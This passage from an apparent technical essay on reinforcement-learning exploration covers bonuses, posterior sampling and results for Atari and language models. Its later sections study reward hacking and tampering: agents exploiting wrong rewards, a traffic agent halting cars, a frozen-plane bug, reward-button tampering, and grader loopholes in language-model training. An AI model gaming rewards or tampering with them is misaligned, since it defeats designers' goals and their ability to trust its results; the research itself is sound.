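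With two actions, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, the bonus is about 8/√n, which is 0.8 after 100 tries and 0.08 after 10,000. An action can have a high rating because it is good or because the agent has hardly tried it. The agent loses nothing by taking a good action, and each try of a worse one shrinks its bonus until its rating falls below the other action's. The agent tries an action that is worse by 0.5 at most about 1,000 times in the million rounds, whereas epsilon-greedy with ε fixed at 0.1 tries it about 50,000 times.

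*Posterior sampling* achieves something similar with random choices. The agent starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the ways its environment might work, and updates it after every reward. Before each decision, it draws one possibility at random according to the current probabilities and acts as if it were true. If an action has a 10% chance of being the best, the agent takes it 10% of the time. When the prior is right, the average loss over T rounds with A actions is at most √(AT log A), or about 1,200 for two actions and a million rounds.

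### Opening the lock

In a problem with many steps, the most informative action may be ten moves away, so the agent has to plan a route to it. The UCB-VI algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from past visits, then computes optimistic values backwards from the last step:

Q(s, a) = min{ 1, r(s, a) + expected V(s′) + 2 √( log(2SAHT/δ) / n(s, a) ) }

V(s′) is the highest rating in the next state, S is the number of states, H is the number of steps, and n(s, a) is the number of visits to (s, a) at the current step. Each value includes the bonuses from later steps, so an untried action deep in the environment raises the rating of the first move towards it.

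A simplified optimistic agent on the 20-step combination lock shows the effect clearly. Suppose the agent knows that the lock is deterministic and assumes that every untried action leads to the full reward of 1. When it picks a wrong action, the episode ends and it records a value of 0 for that action. In the next episode, it repeats the steps it has already solved and takes the other action at the step where it failed. It therefore fails at most once at each step, or 20 times in total, and 10 times on average if it guesses at random. Uniform random play needs about a million episodes because it doesn't use what earlier failures revealed.

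A posterior-sampling agent does equally well if its prior includes only such locks. It samples a complete 20-step code consistent with all its failures so far and follows it until the first mistake.

UCB-VI does not assume a deterministic environment, so it has to try each action many times. Its total loss over T episodes is at most on the order of HS√(AT) times a logarithmic factor. The table shows how many episodes this bound requires before the average loss falls to 0.1, for a lock with two more states than steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

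| Steps in the lock | Episodes to open it by uniform random play | Episodes allowed by the UCB-VI bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 39 million |
| 50 | 10¹⁵ | 1.4 billion |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 21 billion |

For a 20-step lock, the guaranteed bound is worse than guessing. It becomes better as the lock gets longer, because doubling the length from 50 to 100 steps multiplies the bound by 15 and the time guessing takes by about 10¹⁵.

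Optimistic initial values should also stop Jueng's agent from settling for the +5 pit, although Jueng did not test this. If every entry in the Q-table starts at 10, a fall into the pit lowers the value of that move towards 5, while untried moves elsewhere stay at 10. The agent therefore keeps exploring until it finds the goal.

### Measuring novelty when states never repeat

A visit count is no help if the agent never sees the same state twice, as with camera images or long texts. A *pseudo-count* replaces it with an estimate based on similarity. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe the idea, which Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2016, in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* A model predicts the probability p of an observation, trains on that observation once, and then predicts a new probability p′. If the two figures came from simple counting, they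 would equal n/m and (n + 1)/(m + 1), and solving for n gives

n = p (1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

If seeing an observation once more doubles its probability under the model from 0.001 to 0.002, the estimated count n is about 1, so the observation is new to the model. If the probability rises only to 0.00101, n is about 100. The agent receives a bonus of 1/√n.

Another approach describes each situation by a list of numbers, its feature vector φ, and asks whether earlier vectors pointed in similar directions. The *elliptical bonus* is

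φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ, where Σ = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over past situations

and λ is a small constant. Some methods use the square root of this. If every state-action pair has a separate feature, the bonus is 1/(n + λ), so ordinary counts are a special case.

*Prediction-error* bonuses reward the agent when a network fails to predict what happens next. *Random network distillation* (RND) uses an easier prediction task, in which each observation has a fixed answer that a network can learn. A network with fixed random weights maps each observation to an arbitrary vector, and a second network trains to reproduce those vectors on the observations the agent has seen. The bonus is the second network's error, which is small on familiar observations and large on unfamiliar ones.

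### Exploring without a task

Some methods leave out the task's reward altogether. *Maximum-entropy exploration*, which Hazan and colleagues proposed in 2019, makes the agent's visits as even as possible across states. It maximises

−Σ d(s) log d(s)

where d(s) is the share of time spent in state s. This differs from an entropy bonus on actions. On the lock, flipping a coin at every step gives the highest possible action entropy, yet half the episodes end at the first step. To visit all depths equally often, the agent has to learn most of the code.

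The value of another visit to a state depends on how often the agent already goes there, so no fixed reward per state produces even coverage. The usual solution is to build a mixture of policies. The algorithm finds the states that the current mixture rarely visits, trains a policy to reach them, adds that policy to the mixture and repeats.

In *reward-free exploration*, the agent first gathers data without any reward, then receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from those data alone. Jin and colleagues gave guarantees for finite problems in 2020. On Jueng's grid, a record of where each of the four moves leads from every cell is enough to compute the best route whether the pits are worth −10, +5 or +20, without further moves. However, the agent has to learn about regions that may not matter under any reward it later receives, and the resulting policy can only be as good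 as that reward.

### Why the guarantees don't carry over to neural networks

The bounds so far grow with the number of states, which is enormous for images or text. In ordinary supervised learning, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate models. Foster and Rakhlin present two results showing that no such bound holds for reinforcement learning in general.

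In the first, the agent has a list of candidate environments and knows that one of them is correct. With a million candidates and 20 steps, it may still need about a million episodes, although the logarithm of a million is only 14. This is because the list can contain locks with different codes, and failing with one code gives the agent almost no information about the others.

In the second, the optimal Q-values are exactly a weighted sum of d known features. The number of episodes needed can still grow exponentially with the smaller of d and H. The agent could extrapolate from a few accurate values, but it may take exponentially long to obtain any.

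If the transition probabilities are also linear in known features, an algorithm with an elliptical bonus again achieves polynomial guarantees. A neural network learns its features from the data the agent collects, so nobody can confirm this assumption in advance. Policy-gradient guarantees still depend on data that cover the relevant states, and exploration is supposed to provide that coverage.

### The record on Atari games

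*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested prediction-error bonuses on 14 Atari games, most of them hard for earlier methods. Agents with a bonus learned much faster than epsilon-greedy agents and often kept improving after the epsilon-greedy agents had levelled off. In one game, the agent had to resurface at the right time. It learned to do so because the predictor predicted resurfacing poorly, so resurfacing earned a high bonus. The approach failed where the scene changed abruptly, because the predictor could not adapt quickly enough. Nearly every state then earned the same bonus, so the bonus no longer guided exploration.

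Researchers who later reported progress often changed the learning algorithm along with the bonus. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) separated the two effects in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* by adding several recent bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow. The bonuses did not significantly improve scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* or on the wider set of seven hard-exploration games. On games where exploration is easy, they could lower scores, sometimes below those of epsilon-greedy. The result comes from one learner and one training budget, but it suggests that better learners and longer training account for some of the gains that earlier researchers credited to bonuses.

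Results were still mixed in 2026. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method that consistently beat an older ensemble method, bootstrapped DQN, on six Atari games. A rival bonus method, ACB, learned quickly at first on *Pong* but never reached the optimal policy, and settled on a suboptimal one on *Qbert*. No agent did well on *Private Eye*. Directed exploration can therefore also leave an agent with a poor policy, even when the task reward is correct.

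One possible reason is that by the time a policy has learned to reach a novel state, the state is no longer novel and the bonus for reaching it has shrunk. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that training a policy on such a changing bonus is inherently inefficient, and proposes instead to use uncertainty to guide a search through a tree of possible actions.

### Novelty bonuses for language models

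A language model starts with far more knowledge than an untrained Atari agent, so it may be able to judge for itself which answers are unusual. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried counting similar answers. They converted each answer into a vector, sorted the vectors into cells and counted the answers per cell. Most answers landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts were little help in distinguishing lines of reasoning.

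They then used the model's own surprise at its answer,

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(token)

where T is now the number of tokens and π is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. An entropy bonus at a given position is the same whichever token the model picks, but this bonus depends on the choice. A confident wrong answer therefore receives less than a hesitant wrong one, and an unusual correct answer receives more than a routine one. A second version trains several value estimates on different samples of the data and rewards answers on which the estimates disagree. The reported gain was about three points on AIME, or roughly one more problem solved.

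Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) tested an elliptical bonus in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*. They averaged the model's last-layer activations over all tokens of an answer and compressed the result to a vector of 512 numbers. An answer gets a larger bonus when fewer of the other answers to the same prompt have vectors pointing in a similar direction. If three of four answers have the same vector and the fourth answer's vector points in an unrelated direction, each of the three gets a bonus of about 1/3 and the fourth gets about 1.

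They judged the trained models by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Compared with the untrained model, plain GRPO raised pass@k for small k but lowered it for large k, because the trained model had lost some variety. The bonus prevented that loss. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus did as well with 80 attempts as the GRPO model with 256. This is better evidence of wider exploration than a small rise in average accuracy, because it shows that the model still solves problems that plain GRPO makes it less likely to solve.

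The same method can select varied answers from a fixed model without training. For most strong models, it found a correct answer with far fewer checks, but the weakest models gained nothing or did worse. It also did not help when the candidate answers came from high-temperature sampling. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers count as novel without being more likely to be right.

During training, the bonus compares answers only within the current batch, so the model can keep earning it by mixing the same few approaches in each batch. An agent with visit counts would lose its bonus if it kept repeating the same approaches.

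### A bonus is a second reward

Directed exploration usually works by adding the bonus to the task's reward:

total reward = task reward + η × bonus

Unlike potential-based shaping, a novelty bonus does not cancel out over an episode. *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which uses an external model to judge novelty, notes that such bonuses are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also warns that a bonus that never fades may make the final policy suboptimal.

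On Jueng's board, a permanent bonus above 0.42 per step would make staying at the start worth more than walking to the goal. With the 0.1 penalty for moving still applied, staying and collecting a bonus of b on every step would be worth (b − 0.1)/0.05, compared with 6.38 for walking to the goal. A bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the cell, falls below 0.42 by the sixth visit, so it only delays the agent.

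If a television in the starting cell shows a new random picture at every step, an agent that counts each picture as a separate state always sees a first visit, so its bonus stays at 1. A network can't learn to predict the next random picture, so its prediction error doesn't shrink either. The agent stays and watches, which is the right choice under the combined reward. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*. RND works if the television repeats a few pictures, because the second network soon learns the fixed output for each one, but endless new static can keep its error high.

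In the terms used for the pit, watching the television is a shortcut that is optimal under the agent's training reward. The task reward may be correct, but the designer has added a proxy for learning that also rewards the agent for observing randomness.

### Which intrinsic rewards pay for learning?

Viteri and colleagues studied this question by exact calculation, without training an agent. They describe a machine with a display and an alarm that may ring once after an unknown delay or may never ring. At the start, the agent chooses one of two modes and cannot switch later. In *inspection* mode, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display switches off. In *play* mode, the display stays on and shows digits that the agent controls and colours that behave like fair coin flips. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes, and it knows in advance how the display works,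 so it learns nothing by watching the display.

They count one policy as exploring at least as well as another if the first policy's record could be used to generate what the second would have seen, whichever kind of machine the agent faces. An inspecting agent can generate display readings by flipping a coin and copy the alarm readings from its own record. A playing agent cannot generate the inspection result with certainty, because after any period of silence the alarm might still ring later. Inspecting is therefore strictly better exploration than playing.

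| Intrinsic reward | What earns it | Best choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count bonus | Rarely seen observations | Play, over 64 or more steps |
| Surprise | Improbable observations | Play |
| Empowerment | Being able to influence later observations | Play |
| Information gain | A reduction in uncertainty about the machine | Inspection |
| Brier gain | The squared change in the agent's beliefs | Inspection |

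All rows except the first assume that later rewards count for less.

An agent that inspects expects three bits of surprise in total, two about the alarm and one from a random colour at startup. Playing yields more because the agent gets a bit from every colour the display shows, for as long as it runs.

State-coverage objectives can fail in the same way. In a separate three-state example, the policy with the highest state-visitation entropy picks a random state that reveals nothing, then stays there. Visiting states evenly therefore does not guarantee that the agent learns how its environment works.

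Rewarding changes in belief avoids the television, but the result depends on how the reward measures change. In another example, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or three of them one at a time and never the fourth. The undiscounted totals follow from the paper's formulas:

| Reward for a change in beliefs | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4.00 | 3.00 |
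| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger distance | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The last two rewards give the agent more for several small revisions than for one large one, so it chooses to learn less. Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain and Brier gain always favour better exploration when there are finitely many possible worlds and the prior gives each a nonzero probability.

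The alarm example makes the loss from play look larger than it would usually be, because the paper's standard requires accuracy for every possible delay, however unlikely. Under the paper's own prior, an agent is already 99.9% sure after ten silent readings that the alarm will never ring. The four-bit example is more worrying because the agent never recovers the missing bit.

The analysis also assumes that the agent can list all possible worlds and update its beliefs exactly. A neural network has to approximate both, and approximation errors can look like learning. The paper proposes a different score that never ranks worse exploration above better, but no general algorithm can compute it. A simplified version beat the Brier reward in 18 of 22 cases in a small planning study, but an earlier benchmark had produced no wins.

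### Keeping the bonus in check

Lowering η over time eventually removes the bias. UCB does this automatically, because an action's bonus shrinks each time the agent tries it. A schedule based on training time is cruder, because the bonus may be gone before the agent finds the reward it was meant to look for.

Dai and colleagues also cap the bonus relative to the task reward, and give reward hacking as one of their reasons:

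total reward = r + ω × min( |r|/κ, α × B )

Here ω decreases during training, κ sets the cap and α scales the bonus. With ω = 1 and κ = 4, the bonus can raise a correct answer's reward from +1 to at most 1.25 and a wrong answer's from −1 to at most −0.75, so even a very unusual wrong answer scores below every correct one. If wrong answers earn 0 instead of −1, their bonus is capped at 0, and only correct answers can earn one.

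The cap gives less protection under GRPO, which divides each answer's deviation from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If four wrong answers each earn −1 plus bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05, the most novel answer gets an advantage of about +1.3 and the least novel about −1.3. Bonuses ten times larger would give the same advantages. When every answer in a group fails, novelty alone therefore determines what the model learns from that group, however small the bonus is.

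*ExTra* (2026) deals with this by adding the novelty reward after the division, and only for correct answers. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also limits the novelty reward to correct answers, and measures novelty by how unlikely they are under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Because the copy is frozen, the standard for novelty doesn't shift during training, as it would if it were based on the current model.

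Giving the bonus only to correct answers stops the model from earning it for nonsense, but doesn't help on problems the model never solves, which most need exploration. *ExTra* therefore has a separate mechanism that generates new answers from partial ones when every attempt at a prompt fails. An answer also counts as correct whenever the checker accepts it, so an unusual way of fooling the checker would earn the bonus too.

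Many tasks have no checker. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies the elliptical bonus to such tasks, where the reward is easier to exploit. Tuyls and colleagues had listed as an open problem how to explore without verifiable rewards and limit reward hacking there.

A more radical remedy is to train the final model without the bonus. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) uses an RND bonus on a language model's internal activations for exploration and trains a student model separately. The student outperformed the original model even with very large novelty weights, which could easily overwhelm the task reward in an ordinary setup.

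Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) avoid a bonus altogether in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. They train directly for pass@K. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, a small increase in p raises the chance of at least one correct answer in eight by about 7.5 times that increase when p is 1%, and hardly at all when p is 90%. Training on this objective therefore rewards the model more for making rare successes more likely than for making reliable answers more reliable. One version of this method raised pass@256 by 5.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4% on a smaller one, compared with an earlier method for the same objective. The method adds no second reward that the model could exploit, but it can't learn from a problem unless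 at least one sampled answer is correct.

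## When the reward is wrong, does more exploration make the outcome worse?

Better exploration helps an agent find the behaviour that earns the most reward as written. If the written reward is wrong, that behaviour may be an exploit that a weaker explorer would have missed. More exploration can therefore make the outcome worse, though it may first lead the agent away from a poor shortcut. Which effect dominates depends on how hard each behaviour is to find.

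### Three behaviours and one wrong reward

Suppose an agent has settled on a near shortcut. To discover anything else, it has to make several particular non-greedy moves within one episode.

| Behaviour | Non-greedy moves needed | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near shortcut | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Intended route | 4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Remote exploit | 8 | 1 | −1 |

With four actions and ε = 0.2, the agent makes any particular non-greedy move with probability 0.05. If we ignore the greedy moves in between, it completes the intended route about once in 160,000 episodes and the exploit about once in 26 billion. In a million episodes, the agent will almost certainly find the intended route and miss the exploit.

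The next table shows the rewards for different values of ε over a run of that length, assuming that the agent adopts the highest-reward behaviour it has sampled and that the exploit stays eight moves away throughout. The rewards are from the final greedy policy, averaged over many runs.

| ε | Chance of finding the intended route | Chance of finding the exploit | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
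| 0.04 | 1% | almost 0 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.08 | 15% | almost 0 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 0.004% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | almost 100% | 1% | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | almost 100% | 23% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | almost 100% | 92% | 0.97 | −0.85 |

The proxy reward never falls as exploration grows, while the true reward rises and then collapses. A designer who tracks only the proxy would conclude that ε = 0.8 works best.

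The good result at ε = 0.2 is an exploration failure by the definition used so far, because the agent settles for 0.6 when 1 is available. Because the reward is wrong, fixing this failure makes the outcome worse for the designer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* lists several works that propose limiting an agent's optimisation power when its objective may be wrong.

 The list in that 2026 paper also includes work by Gao and colleagues on what happens as optimisation pressure on a proxy increases.

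The safe range can be wide or narrow. At ε = 0.2, it runs from roughly 160,000 episodes to 26 billion. But if the exploit is only four more moves from the intended route, the agent needs another 160,000 episodes to find it after adopting that route. Small improvements can lead an agent to an exploit in the same way that they help it escape a shortcut.

Directed exploration narrows the range further. If each route works like a combination lock, an optimistic agent with four actions needs only a few dozen episodes to find both routes. It keeps searching after it finds the intended route, because untried actions might still give the full reward of 1.

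These numbers are invented, and a different arrangement would change the result. If the exploit were closer than the intended route, more exploration would lower the true reward from 0 to −1, and no intermediate amount would produce the good outcome. If the intended route had the highest proxy reward, more exploration would only help.

An exploration rule can't tell discoveries from exploits, since both are unusual behaviours that earn a high reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems. In one, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked to professional players like an operator's mistake but turned out to be brilliant. In another, a game-playing agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to fake success. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both kinds of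 surprise. Their collection can't show how common either kind is, because they selected the cases for being surprising.

### What happened when researchers made agents more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of whether stronger agents do more harm under a wrong reward. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward separately.

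In one traffic task, the true reward favoured short commutes and the proxy favoured high average speed. The agent controlled some of the cars on a slip road that joined a highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the highway cars, which were more numerous, never had to brake. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute time, because the stopped cars never arrived.

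As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases it fell abruptly as the agent's behaviour changed, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. The three-behaviour example would lead us to expect a sudden drop when an agent first adopts an exploit. But these transitions appear between separately trained networks of different sizes, so something other than failing to find the exploit may have kept the smaller networks from using it.

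Pan and colleagues varied four things but not the exploration rule, so how each one relates to exploration is a matter of interpretation.

| What they varied | Proxy reward | True reward | Bearing on exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size, all tasks | Generally rose | Fell for five of nine proxies | Little. Size mainly affects which policies the network can represent and learn. |
| Training steps, *Riverraid* | Rose | Rose at first, then fell | The most direct. More steps give more chances to sample an exploit, but also more updates. |
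| Precision of actions, traffic | Roughly constant | Fell | Partial. The agent can try actions that were unavailable before, but searches no differently. |
| Accuracy of observations, COVID | Roughly constant | Fell slightly | Little. The agent can tell more situations apart. |

In the two rows with a constant proxy reward, agents lost true reward while gaining almost nothing under the proxy. This doesn't fit the simple account in which a stronger agent finds an exploit with a higher proxy reward. The agents may have moved between behaviours with about the same proxy reward, so training on the proxy would not have favoured the better one.

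The training-steps result is the most relevant to this question, but it comes from one game and one proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement. The paper's summary of all nine proxies lists this kind of error on *Riverraid* as harmless, probably because the summary reflects the runs that varied network size. If so, a wrong reward that looks safe as the network grows can still look harmful as training continues.

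More capable agents didn't always do worse on the true reward. A second *Riverraid* proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, which earned them a high proxy reward.

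Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were bad measures of the true reward. Over 30 episodes per policy, proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most cases, including some where hacking occurred. The correlation was usually higher early in training than for the policy with the best proxy score. Because the correlation depends on which states a policy visits, a check on early behaviour can make a proxy look more reliable than it will be once the agent has explored further.

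### Visiting every state doesn't reveal a wrong reward

On Jueng's +20 board, an agent that falls into a pit a thousand times receives +20 a thousand times. Nothing it observes there tells it that the designer wanted −10. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study this problem by giving each state s a corruption function C:

observed reward in s = C( s, true reward in s )

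The agent sees only the observed reward, but the researchers measure its regret in true reward. Their examples include a boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon, hit the same targets repeatedly for points, and lost every race. They also imagine a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower.

If every true reward and every form of corruption is possible, no agent can do well in all cases. If rewards range from 0 to 1, every world has a mirror world where each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts identically in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so a high total in one means a low total in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the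 worst possible agent.

They then make the problem much easier by assuming that the agent can reach every state and stay there, that most states have a reasonable true reward, and that only a few rewards are corrupt. Suppose there are ten states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. An ordinary learner visits them all and stays where it sees 1. If two states are corrupt, the state it chose may have a true reward of only 0.1, and the state where it saw 0.1 may have a true reward of 1. The agent then gets 0.9 less true reward than it could on every step, forever. Exploring more won't help, because the agent will see the same reward each time it revisits a state.

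Everitt and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent can suffer the same loss even if it tries to maximise the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence of it. An agent with good prior knowledge of which errors are likely could often do better, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the observed reward.

Exploration does help if the agent can check one state's reward from another. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which gives false readings. An agent that sees only the current state's reward reads 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the agent can instead read both rewards from either state and gets 0 and 1 each time, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because otherwise both states would be giving false readings.

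In general, let q be the largest number of states that can give false readings. The agent can learn every true reward if it can read each one from a state known to be reliable, or from more than 2q states, so that a majority vote is always right. Everitt and colleagues show that even a random walk collects enough readings in an average time of at most

4 D A^(2D) S³

steps. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the average time needed to travel between the two states furthest apart by the best route. On an open five-by-five grid with four moves, D is 8 and the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps. It is very loose, but the exponent shows the usual weakness of random exploration. An agent that deliberately visited each state would finish far sooner, so here better exploration is plainly an advantage.

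The extra readings might come from a supervisor's actions, stories about how people behave, or occasional careful evaluations by a person. They help only if their errors vary from place to place, because a mistake that a supervisor makes everywhere would win the majority vote.

### Why a guarantee of optimality can require walking into traps

Everitt and colleagues' easy environments contain no traps, and most convergence proofs also assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. That is false for a robot that can destroy itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examine what happens without this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

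They call an agent strongly *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate,

V*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1

as the history h grows. V(h) is the value of the agent's policy from its present position, and V*(h) is the best value possible from that same position. An agent in a trap can therefore satisfy the definition, as long as it makes the best of the trap.

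Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it. Losing access means that, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it can't destroy itself.

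The agent can never rule out a world that matches everything it has observed so far but gives the maximum reward for some course of action it has neglected. To be optimal in that world too, it must keep trying every course of action for as long as opportunities recur. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%, and that chance keeps falling with further attempts.

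The agent won't necessarily meet every trap, since one can close off the others. For example, a robot locked in a room can no longer fall off a cliff. The proof assumes that the environment offers no way to collect nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the result holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

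Epsilon-greedy is not among those agents. With ε = 1/t, for example, it may miss features of an environment that appear only at exponentially growing intervals. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that an ordinary agent will destroy itself, but it does imply that designers who want a guarantee of optimality in every such environment must accept this danger. This holds even if the reward is correct, because an agent can learn from falling into a pit that ends an episode, but not from a fall that destroys it.

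Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. The tradeoff is that it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

### Will an agent learn to seek reward itself?

As with other actions, an agent may or may not try pressing a button that delivers reward. *Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that computes or delivers the reward. Researchers disagree about whether training leads agents towards it.

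Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that more exploration usually doesn't make the outcome worse when the reward is wrong. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to repeat the behaviour that led to it. The robot may come to understand that pressing the button would produce reward, but it has only been rewarded for dealing with rubbish, so no update has made it more likely to press the button. A capable robot that aims to clear away rubbish might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to do something else.

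The opposing argument starts from the convergence guarantees for methods such as Q-learning. If tampering yields the most reward, an agent that meets the conditions of those guarantees ends up tampering. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer gwern has argued against Turner that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

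Turner replies that the guarantees don't apply to real agents, because an agent that tried every action would soon kill itself, so nobody will build one that explores so thoroughly. One objection is that a robot might press the button by accident early in training. Turner answers that the designer should keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences of pressing it.

Turner's claim and the guarantees are both conditional, and both can be true because they assume different coverage. Turner assumes the agent doesn't tamper during training, because exploration is limited, the designer blocks access or the agent itself avoids it. The guarantees apply when the agent tries tampering often enough to learn its value. If tampering is the remote exploit in the three-behaviour example, Turner's case corresponds to a run of a million episodes at ε = 0.2, and the guarantees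 describe the same agent with unlimited time.

Turner is right that a convergence theorem implies little about a run that doesn't meet its conditions. But the protection against tampering depends on how far the run has explored, so longer training or a better exploration method can remove it. Relying on this protection requires an estimate of how rarely the agent will sample tampering, which the argument doesn't include.

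The claim that an action the agent never samples receives no training is also strictly true only for a table of separate entries. In a neural network, rewarding related actions could make tampering more likely before the agent first tries it. Pretraining also exposes language models to text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world, and says it does not analyse the effect of pretraining.

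Coverage also affects which aim the agent learns. Turner points out that if a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training reinforces seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things equally. Training can separate these aims only if the agent visits situations where they conflict. An agent that explores more widely visits more such situations, and in each one the update reinforces whatever behaviour gets the written reward.

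Most harmful exploits, however, need no tampering. The traffic agent that stopped its cars on the slip road did not alter the reward calculation. It used an ordinary action that was always available. Reward hacking is defined here by what an agent does, so it can occur whether or not the agent aims at reward. Even if Turner is right about tampering, an agent can still learn any exploit close to its normal behaviour. Most of the loopholes that researchers have measured in language-model training are close to normal behaviour in this way.

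### When exploration helps despite a wrong reward

A wrong reward can still rank the intended behaviour first. On the +5 board, for example, an agent that explores enough to find the goal does better under both the proxy and the true reward. If a demonstration of the intended behaviour earns more proxy reward than the agent does, the agent could find that better behaviour by exploring more, though an exploit may earn even more proxy reward.

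Exploration can also expose errors in the reward to a designer who monitors the agent. In the three-behaviour example, the agent would almost certainly not complete the exploit in a million episodes at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.8, it completes the exploit about once in 390,000 episodes. A designer who ran the agent at ε = 0.8 in a simulator could find the exploit, lower its proxy reward below 0.6 and train again. The intended route would then have the highest proxy reward of the three behaviours, and stronger exploration would no longer do harm.

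This works only where sampling the exploit is harmless, so it suits a simulator better than a hospital or a road. The designer must also recognise the exploit, but can tell from a log of proxy rewards only that some episodes scored unusually well. Someone has to judge the behaviour without relying on the proxy reward, as with Everitt and colleagues' corrupted states.

Automatic detection is a weak substitute so far. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a new policy's choices with those of a trusted policy and flag large differences. They scored each detector by how often it rated a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best result was 88.9%, but every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. A large difference from the trusted policy can also mean the agent has found a better way to do the job.

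A log with no exploits is also limited evidence. If a million independent episodes contain no exploit, we can be 95% confident that its frequency is below about three in a million. A run a thousand times as long could still contain around 3,000 exploits. This bound applies only to the policy and exploration rule that produced the log, so a designer who raises ε, adds a novelty bonus or trains the policy further has to check again.

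## Which loophole does a language model exploit first?

GRPO can reinforce an exploit only if the model writes it during training and the grader accepts it. Before training starts, a developer can measure how often the model writes an exploit and how often the grader accepts it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine them into a single number, the *exposure* of an exploit:

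exposure = N × propensity × acceptance rate

N is the number of answers the model samples per training step. Propensity is the share of the starting model's answers that use the exploit, and the acceptance rate is the share of those answers that the grader marks correct. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

In a run with 256 answers per step, an exploit that makes up 1% of the answers and that the grader accepts 60% of the time would earn about 1.5 rewards per step. A second exploit that makes up 0.4% of the answers and is accepted 90% of the time would earn about 0.9. The second is the worse flaw in the grader, but the first earns rewards faster, so exposure predicts that the model will exploit it first.

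### Fourteen planted exploits and seven judges

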